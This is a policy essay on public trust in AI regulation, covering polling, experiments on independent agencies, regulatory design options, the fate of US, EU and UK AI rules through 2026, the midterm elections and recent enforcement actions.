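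British pollsters have asked about an existing body, the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), a government organization that tests advanced AI models. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 adults, reported in ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 74% supported making the institute a regulator and 82% supported mandatory testing by it. ControlAI campaigns for such measures, and its published results do not show how people would choose between the institute and other regulators. In the *UK AI Compass*, 78% supported giving the institute, or a similar body, real powers to make AI systems safe.

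Support is even higher for an unnamed regulator. According to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*, 89% of the British public backed an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers in a poll for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization. The institute itself favors stricter rules, and Parker (2025) argues on its behalf in *Great (public) expectations* that AI should be "safe before sale". NatCen reports that a smaller share, 58%, named an independent regulator as the right body to regulate AI. The 89% probably reflects how easily people agree with a single attractive proposal.

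The British public also seems comfortable with giving regulators strong powers. In a survey of more than 3,500 people described in Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*, nearly nine in ten thought it important that government or regulators be able to stop the use of AI products that pose a risk of serious harm. More than 75% wanted government or independent regulators, rather than companies alone, to oversee AI safety.

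### Independence and expertise

The polls cannot show whether people like independent experts because they are independent or because they are experts. Experiments on other policies suggest that expertise matters more, at least when independence means freedom from politicians.

Miller and Reeves, in *Attitudes Toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions*, ran four survey experiments on whether Americans prefer a president to hand a decision to a commission. People approved of presidents who did so about as much as those who didn't, and they did not think a commission's policies would be more effective. Moving a decision away from a politician does not seem to win support by itself, although people may assume that a commission appointed by the president will do what the president wants.

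Two experiments used the European Food Safety Authority, a European Union agency that gives scientific advice. Rimkutė and Mazepus (2025), in *Citizens' perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies*, told 1,476 Dutch people about the agency's assessment of whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. They varied whether the description stressed the scientific basis of the work, and whether it said the agency had a good reputation, said it had a bad one or didn't mention its reputation. Stressing the science made people more willing to accept the agency and its decisions. A bad reputation made them substantially less willing, while a good one made no notable difference. The effect of a bad reputation was smaller when people also read about the scientific basis.

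In the other experiment, Mazepus and Rimkutė (2026), in *Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy*, told 1,519 people in Slovakia and Finland that their parliament was pressing the agency to change its advice on storing aged meat. Whether the agency resisted or gave in had no direct effect on how legitimate people thought it was. People saw it as more legitimate when a respected outside scientific authority endorsed the advice, and when the agency sounded caring and sincere.

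These results may not fully apply to AI. Few people have strong feelings about aged meat, and people might care more about political pressure if the president ordered an agency to approve a dangerous AI model. Neither experiment varied independence from industry, which may be what people most want from an AI regulator. Still, the results suggest that a new AI agency should explain its methods and ask outside scientists to check them, because one early scandal could reduce trust more than several successes would raise it. Credible outsiders could be hard to find if many leading specialists work for AI companies or depend on their funding.

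### An agency or licensed private testers

The most familiar design is an expert agency whose own engineers examine each new model. This mainly addresses doubts about government's competence, if the agency pays enough to attract good people. To address doubts about government's will to regulate, Congress could also give the agency's head a long fixed term and, as far as the courts allow, protection from being fired for unpopular decisions.

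The agency would still depend on the companies it regulates for information about their models, and perhaps for the computers it needs to run its tests. The people best able to test a model are also the people AI companies want to hire. An examiner who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason to be gentle with it, even if nobody makes an improper offer. Congress could give the agency a legal right to full access, and could ban examiners for, say, two years from joining a company they have tested. But that ban would also put off some of the best applicants.

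The protections that make an agency independent stop a president from forcing it to approve a dangerous model, but they also make it harder to replace an agency head who approves everything. Voters cannot remove the head directly, and their representatives can do so only with difficulty. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the agency to explain its decisions in public and letting outsiders sue if it fails to carry out a required test.

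Fathom promotes licensed private verifiers, which come closer to the independent experts people prefer in polls. The government would license several private organizations to test models, and a company would need approval from one of them before releasing a model. People in Fathom's focus groups worried most that government regulators lack expertise and cannot keep pace. Private testers could pay higher salaries than an agency to attract experts, and might keep up better with the technology.

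Its main weakness is that companies would probably choose and pay their own testers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the mortgage investments they issued, and the agencies gave high ratings to many risky ones. Even honest testers would not solve the problem if companies could shop around. Suppose each of five testers has an independent 10% chance of missing a serious danger in a model. The company would have a 10% chance of getting the model approved if it had to accept the first result, but a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) if it could keep trying until a tester approved it.

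Government could prevent this by assigning the verifier or by making every failed test count. It could check verifiers by giving them models with planted dangers and revoking the license of any verifier that often missed the dangers. That is probably easier than testing every new model, but officials would still have to do it well and be willing to punish a verifier that powerful companies like. So private verifiers reduce the public's need to trust government but don't remove it. They may also be less accountable than an agency, because private firms do not usually have to open their records to the public.

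### Automatic duties and review dates

Some people think officials can regulate AI companies but will not stand up to them. Legislators could respond by writing legal duties that take effect automatically. For example, if a model helped cause a serious accident, the company might have to withdraw it until it passed a new test, unless the head of the agency signed a public order allowing it to stay on sale. An official under the company's influence could then no longer help it by quietly doing nothing, but would have to act openly and take the blame if there were another accident.

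An automatic duty still needs somebody to enforce it, and it works only if the trigger is well chosen. For example, a law might require tests for any model built with more than a certain amount of computing power. As methods improve, companies may be able to build equally dangerous models with less, and the law would not require tests for those. A trigger set too low would delay harmless products and make the law unpopular.

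Automatic duties can also discourage companies from reporting accidents honestly. If reporting an accident means withdrawing a profitable model, a company has a strong reason to decide that the accident was not serious. If the duties were triggered only by what companies chose to disclose, the most dishonest company would have the lightest burden, so the law would need heavy penalties for concealment and ways for employees, customers and outside researchers to report accidents themselves.

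Scheduled review addresses the worry that the law will fall behind the technology. Congress could require the agency to propose new tests every year and require itself to review the whole law every three years. Regular reviews give people who doubt government a reason to think a weak first version can improve. But they also give companies regular chances to weaken the law, often when the public has stopped paying attention.

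If the law expires when Congress misses the deadline, opponents only have to delay a vote to end it, and people who doubt Congress will expect that to happen. If the old law stays in force instead, delay cannot end it, but its tests may become outdated. Congress could let the agency update the technical details in the meantime, but this would leave more decisions to unelected officials.

### Letting people see the work

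Publishing inspection results could ease doubts about a regulator's competence and will, because people could judge it by what it does. Buell, Porter and Norton (2021), in *Surfacing the Submerged State*, tested a similar idea called operational transparency, which means letting people see the work that goes into a service. Residents of Boston used a phone app to report problems such as potholes and graffiti, and some later received a photograph of the city's work on their request. Over the next 13 months, these users submitted 60% more requests than users who received no photographs. The effect was strongest among people whose earlier requests had received at least a moderately good response.

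Buell, Porter and Norton (2017) explain in a working-paper version that users received a photograph only if the crew that did the work happened to post one, so the city did not choose the recipients at random. They compared each user's behavior before and after the first photograph, which rules out fixed differences between users as an explanation. But people who were becoming more active anyway also had more chances to receive a photograph, so the photographs may not have caused all of the increase.

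In a randomized experiment, Boston residents saw one of three versions of a website about requests to the city. The first showed only totals. The second added a map of requests that people had just made or the city had just handled, and people who saw it became 14% more trusting and 12% more supportive of government. The third also showed the large backlog of unfinished work, and people who saw it were neither more nor less trusting than those who saw only totals.

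The working paper reports 125 participants, with an average age of 23. On its measure of trust, the map's effect was 0.33 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.59. The results are too imprecise to rule out that showing the backlog does some harm, but there is no sign that the city would have kept more trust by hiding it.

The 2017 paper also reports an experiment in which 554 Americans watched either a five-minute animation about the growth of an imaginary town or a clip from a computer game. In the animation, government builds roads, makes businesses reduce pollution and inspects restaurants. The animation raised trust in government by 0.24 SD and support for paying higher taxes for domestic programs by 0.28 SD, but it did not make people more willing to give the government part of a $100 gift card they might win. Like an advertisement, it shows what government achieves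 and leaves out its failures. It may also have raised support by reminding people of the benefits, since other experiments have found that trust alone has little effect on support for policies.

An AI regulator would find it harder to show its work than an agency that can publish photographs of repaired potholes. Most people cannot tell whether a safety test was any good, and many would not trust the regulator's own account of it. The regulator also could not publish every detail, because explaining exactly how a model helped testers plan an attack might help real attackers. It could publish facts that are easier to check, such as which models failed, what the companies changed and how many models are waiting for a test. It could also let selected outside scientists repeat some of the tests.

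Buell and colleagues suggest that photographs work partly by showing effort and partly by convincing people that reporting a problem achieves something. That belief is close to external efficacy, so strengthening it might also help incident reporting. If an employee reports a dangerous fault and later learns that the company had to fix it, they and others may be more willing to report the next one. An automatic receipt would probably do much less. If the agency never acts on reports, showing people its work will only confirm their doubts.

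### Companies and countries outside the rule

International rules would address the fatalist's point about other countries more directly, but Americans are not especially keen on them. Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment had no clear preference for international over national rules. In the Fathom survey that Axios describes, support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% if it required the United States to give up some control.

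Countries could keep more control by agreeing on common tests and inspecting their own companies. Americans would then have to trust foreign governments to inspect honestly, but in Pew's research members of both parties distrusted China to regulate AI. Inspectors from other countries could check, but letting them into American laboratories would give up some of the control people want to keep.

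## How AI rules have fared in legislatures, elections and enforcement

Since 2025, politicians have weakened or postponed several AI rules, mostly because companies or party leaders pressed them to, or because they feared falling behind other countries. In none of the best-known cases was the deciding factor clearly that the public had given up on regulation. But few voters ranked AI among their main concerns, so politicians had little reason to expect voters to punish them for weakening a rule.

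### Five decisions about AI rules

| Rule | What politicians decided | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on enforcing state AI laws | The Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025, by 99 votes to 1 | Congress is still arguing about overriding state laws |
| California's SB 53 | The governor signed it in September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The governor signed it in December 2025, on condition of amendments | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
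| EU AI Act | Lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems | Most of those duties start in December 2027 |
| British AI bill | The government chose to seek international principles first | No bill |

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies wanted the ban, and its supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would help China catch up. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, partly because they would have lost powers of their own. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, but that result overstates how many senators disliked the idea. After a last-minute compromise collapsed, even Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the ban, voted to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.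 The FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill now in the House, would also override some state AI laws.

California's AI safety law is much weaker than the bill its legislature first passed. That bill, SB 1047, passed in 2024 and would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several of California's Democrats in Congress opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then introduced SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, and protects whistleblowers. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, and no model has to pass a government test. The law gives California incident reporting, which demands the least of government, but no power to stop a release.

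New York's RAISE Act was also weakened before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology companies lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign only after legislative leaders accepted amendments that dropped the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million and brought the law close to California's.

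Political pressure and late preparation both contributed to Europe's delay, and their effects are hard to separate. Companies and the US government pressed for it, and European leaders worried that their own firms were falling behind. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late, and some countries had not appointed the authorities meant to enforce the law. Duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire, were due in August 2026 but now begin in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, already apply.

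Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers were delaying a bill, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. A parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham instead called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and Business Quarter reported that he wanted international principles to come before a British law. Large majorities of Britons favor binding AI rules, so lack of public support does not explain the delay. Putting international principles first makes most sense if one country's rules achieve little alone, which is a milder form of the fatalist's argument. If that is Burnham's reasoning, politicians rather than the public are acting on the argument.

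### Whether resignation played a part

The public mood hardly changed between July 2025, when senators protected state laws, and five months later, when Hochul weakened one, so it cannot explain the different outcomes. The strength of the organized opposition explains them better. Governors and attorneys general fought the federal ban because it threatened their own authority, while nobody with comparable power had a stake in keeping New York's larger fines.

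Resignation could still have mattered without leaving a record. A governor who gets 50 calls about a bill instead of 5,000 can't tell whether the other 4,950 people had given up, were busy or had never heard of it. Resignation would probably do the most damage by keeping bills from being introduced at all, and those bills never become well-known cases. Looking only at well-known fights may therefore understate its importance.

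Five cases are also very few, and the two state laws come from Democratic states that are home to many of the companies and investors affected. The cases are decent evidence that AI rules can fail or be weakened for reasons unrelated to public despair, but they provide almost no evidence of how much stronger the New York law might have been if its supporters had expected their calls to work.

### How much voters care about AI

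AI is rising quickly as a political issue from a low base. In December 2025, 7% of Americans put it among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to deal with, according to Navigator Research. The share was 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, about level with crime and taxes. Inflation and the cost of living stood at 61%, jobs and the economy at 44%, and health care at 41%.

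This growth came while most adults doubted government's ability to regulate AI, so doubt did not stop people from wanting politicians to deal with it. The 21% probably misses some worried people, because those who think Congress is useless on AI have a reason to leave the issue off the list.

Whether AI appears to have mattered in the November 2026 midterm elections depends heavily on how pollsters asked. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects two polls from October. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a post-election survey by the Republican polling firm Cygnal, and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an exit poll.

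| Poll | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | AI or data centers as the most important issue for one's vote, in the respondent's own words | Under 0.5% |
| Cygnal | AI as what drove one's vote | 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI as the country's most important problem | 3% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers as a crucial or major factor in one's vote | 56% |

The first three polls compared AI with every other issue, so they could miss people who care a lot about AI but more about rent. The exit poll measured how much AI and data centers mattered to voters, who can call any number of issues a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. AI was probably a secondary concern for many voters and the deciding one for very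 few.

A small group can still matter if it is determined enough. Brad Carson, who leads the pro-safety campaign network Public First, told supporters that politics is about "stitching together intense voters". Hashim and colleagues point out that gun safety and abortion have never been among most voters' top five issues, yet people who vote on them alone can swing an election. Doubt about government threatens such a movement more than it threatens support in polls, because the movement needs its few supporters to keep turning up.

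### The midterms

Democrats won about 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale. Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, had taken opposing sides on AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Public First, which gets much of its money from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

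Leading the Future spent $4.8 million of this supporting Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Gage says the network also lost competitive races in Montana and North Carolina. However, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, treats South Carolina as the only competitive race the network entered.

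Public First's results followed party lines. Of the nine candidates Gage lists, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. In one Florida district, Public First backed the Republican and Leading the Future backed the Democrat, who won. One would expect these results if the national swing to the Democrats decided these races and AI money made little difference.

Two other groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against candidates they considered too close to the AI industry. All 11 of their targets lost, though that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because he was on both groups' lists. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans, so the swing against their party could explain those losses. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California.

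Campaign groups' own win rates mean even less, because they include races the groups' candidates were expected to win. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group, advertised a success rate of about 92%, but its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't*). In the first 12 competitive races called, the side that crypto and AI groups supported lost nine (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

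Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose their seats had a record of promoting AI. This means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had the same record. Most Republicans in swing districts may have had one.

The parties evidently thought AI could sway some votes. The Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centers in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races, and technology ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the party's success partly to voters' anxiety about AI. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, argue that AI probably influenced voters through other issues, including corruption and a sense that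 government serves wealthy interests. That sense is a doubt about officials' will, which people can act on by voting them out, so distrust may have led some people to vote.

Voters were even clearer about data centers. In 41 local contests, they approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. The only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected a proposed review requirement. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek's panel that people felt the world was "less and less in their control". Feeling powerless evidently didn't keep them from voting for restrictions. But they were already at the polling place, and a town has obvious power over what companies build there. Calling a senator about a testing rule takes more effort and is much less certain to achieve anything.

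### What the elections changed for AI rules

Before November, legislators had reason to fear the industry's money. In June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for a New York House seat. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, but he lost to Micah Lasher. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry is unlikely to have gained an ally, but other legislators may have noticed that writing an AI law can draw an $8 million campaign against them. In November, Wiener, who wrote California's law, won a House seat with Public First's support.

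That fear has probably faded. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, though it still had over $20 million after the election. Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, one that requires testing and government approval for the most powerful models. Trahan (2026), who sponsors the FRONTIER Act with the Republican Jay Obernolte, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver.

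Despite the favorable mood, Democrats have only 55 senators and need five more votes to end debate on a bill. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks the defeat could persuade Trump to sign, but this is a guess, because Trump is unpredictable. If a veto kills the bill, public resignation will again have had little to do with the failure, although the failure could well increase resignation afterward.

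### Why AI has not divided the parties

Politicians usually raise an issue when it wins them supporters. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking about AI wins supporters, using a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some participants read one of three statements about AI and automation by an imaginary politician, and the rest read none. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two.

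The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene and whether people would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. Among people who read none of the statements, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign. The table shows how each statement changed those shares.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
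| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement increased the share of people who wanted government to act, but not the share willing to sign anything. The balanced statement also raised demand for government action, but it lowered willingness to sign. Support and action did not move together here, nor did they in Kuziemko and colleagues' results on the estate tax.

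Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have little to gain from making AI a bigger issue. The statements mostly influenced people who initially held the opposite view. This moved opinion toward the middle, which does little to help a party that wants to set itself apart. The drop in willingness to sign came from people who had no clear view of AI beforehand. Perhaps a politician's speech made the issue seem more complicated or partisan to them.

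The experiment does not show whether these people were resigned. The researchers asked participants for reasons for or against intervention and used mistrust of politicians as one category for sorting the answers, but they merged the categories for their main analysis. About 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only around 3% did so when a link appeared at the end of the survey. This gap is not necessarily a sign of resignation, since participants may have lost interest within a few minutes.

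The results are also about jobs rather than safety, and they date from October and November 2024, before AI became a prominent issue. In a follow-up about two months later, the statements no longer affected people's policy views. Still, AI safety had not become a partisan fight by the 2026 midterms. Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (skeptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic) and found the parties' averages close on safety and regulation but far apart on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Among voters, however, Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor on the same panel as Mamo, saw little difference between the parties on data centers in places that voted for restrictions.

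This mostly helps AI rules, because legislators can support them without breaking with their party. But it also means no party has yet made AI safety its own cause and mobilized its supporters.

### Legal power

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. California could act before anyone got hurt because driverless cars need the state's permission to operate.

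The order was only a partial success. Waymo had already paused freeway rides once that year, and by November 30 it had issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix. The ban could also lead to some injuries by sending passengers back to ordinary cars. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, though that may not hold on freeways.

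US officials have no comparable permit system for AI models, so they have had to rely on older laws. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI that month, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors and using the legal approach from New Mexico's case against Meta.

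Anthropic has said that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. But these powers mostly let officials punish a company after it has misled or harmed people. They may also give companies a reason to avoid making safety promises, since a company that makes none is harder to accuse of breaking one. WilmerHale advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments". A testing rule would remove that reason by making the tests compulsory.

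Congress can also investigate. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) keeps a running list of the inquiries Democrats say they will open in January. Morrison Foerster warns in *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) that subpoenas are hard to enforce and that Congress and the recipient usually settle. Hearings can embarrass a company or an agency, but they cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

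### Expertise and speed

California's officials needed little expertise to see that a car had driven into a closed road, but dangerous abilities in an AI model are much harder to spot. The limited evidence on whether officials could do it is not very encouraging. The federal center that tests AI models has changed its name twice since it began as the US AI Safety Institute. WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how changes in the center's leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence, and how staffing and budget cuts have weakened the federal cybersecurity agency. These agencies lost people because of politicians' decisions about money and staff, not because AI is too difficult for governments, so doubt that government is able to regulate AI can begin as doubt that it is willing to.

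*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Across both, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. Only 30% thought they were likely to face such decisions in the next few years, and 57% thought it unlikely, but by November 2026 dozens of communities were voting on data centers.

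The survey is old, and it measured how prepared officials felt, which may differ from how well they would do. County commissioners also wouldn't be the people testing advanced models. But many of these officials, like much of the public, wanted rules for AI even though they didn't feel ready to handle it. Officials' support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

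Governments have acted quickly when they could withdraw a permission, but slowly when they had to build something new. The FTC began its investigation in the summer of 2026 and was still demanding testimony in late October. Europe postponed its main duties for high-risk AI by 16 months, partly because standards and enforcement bodies were not ready. A US government group called the Super Intelligence Force did not meet until October 2026, when it assigned an official to set up incident reporting. Companies release new models every few months, so if a regulator takes a year to prepare, several will come out before it is ready.

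Enforcement cases give a biased picture of government. An order against Waymo makes the news, but an agency's quiet failure to check a company does not, so officials look more active than they are. The cases can also understate government's influence, because a company that fixes a problem for fear of an investigation leaves no case to count. None of these cases involved officials examining the safety tests of a powerful new model and refusing to let a company release it. Until a government tries to do that, people can only guess from weaker examples whether it could.
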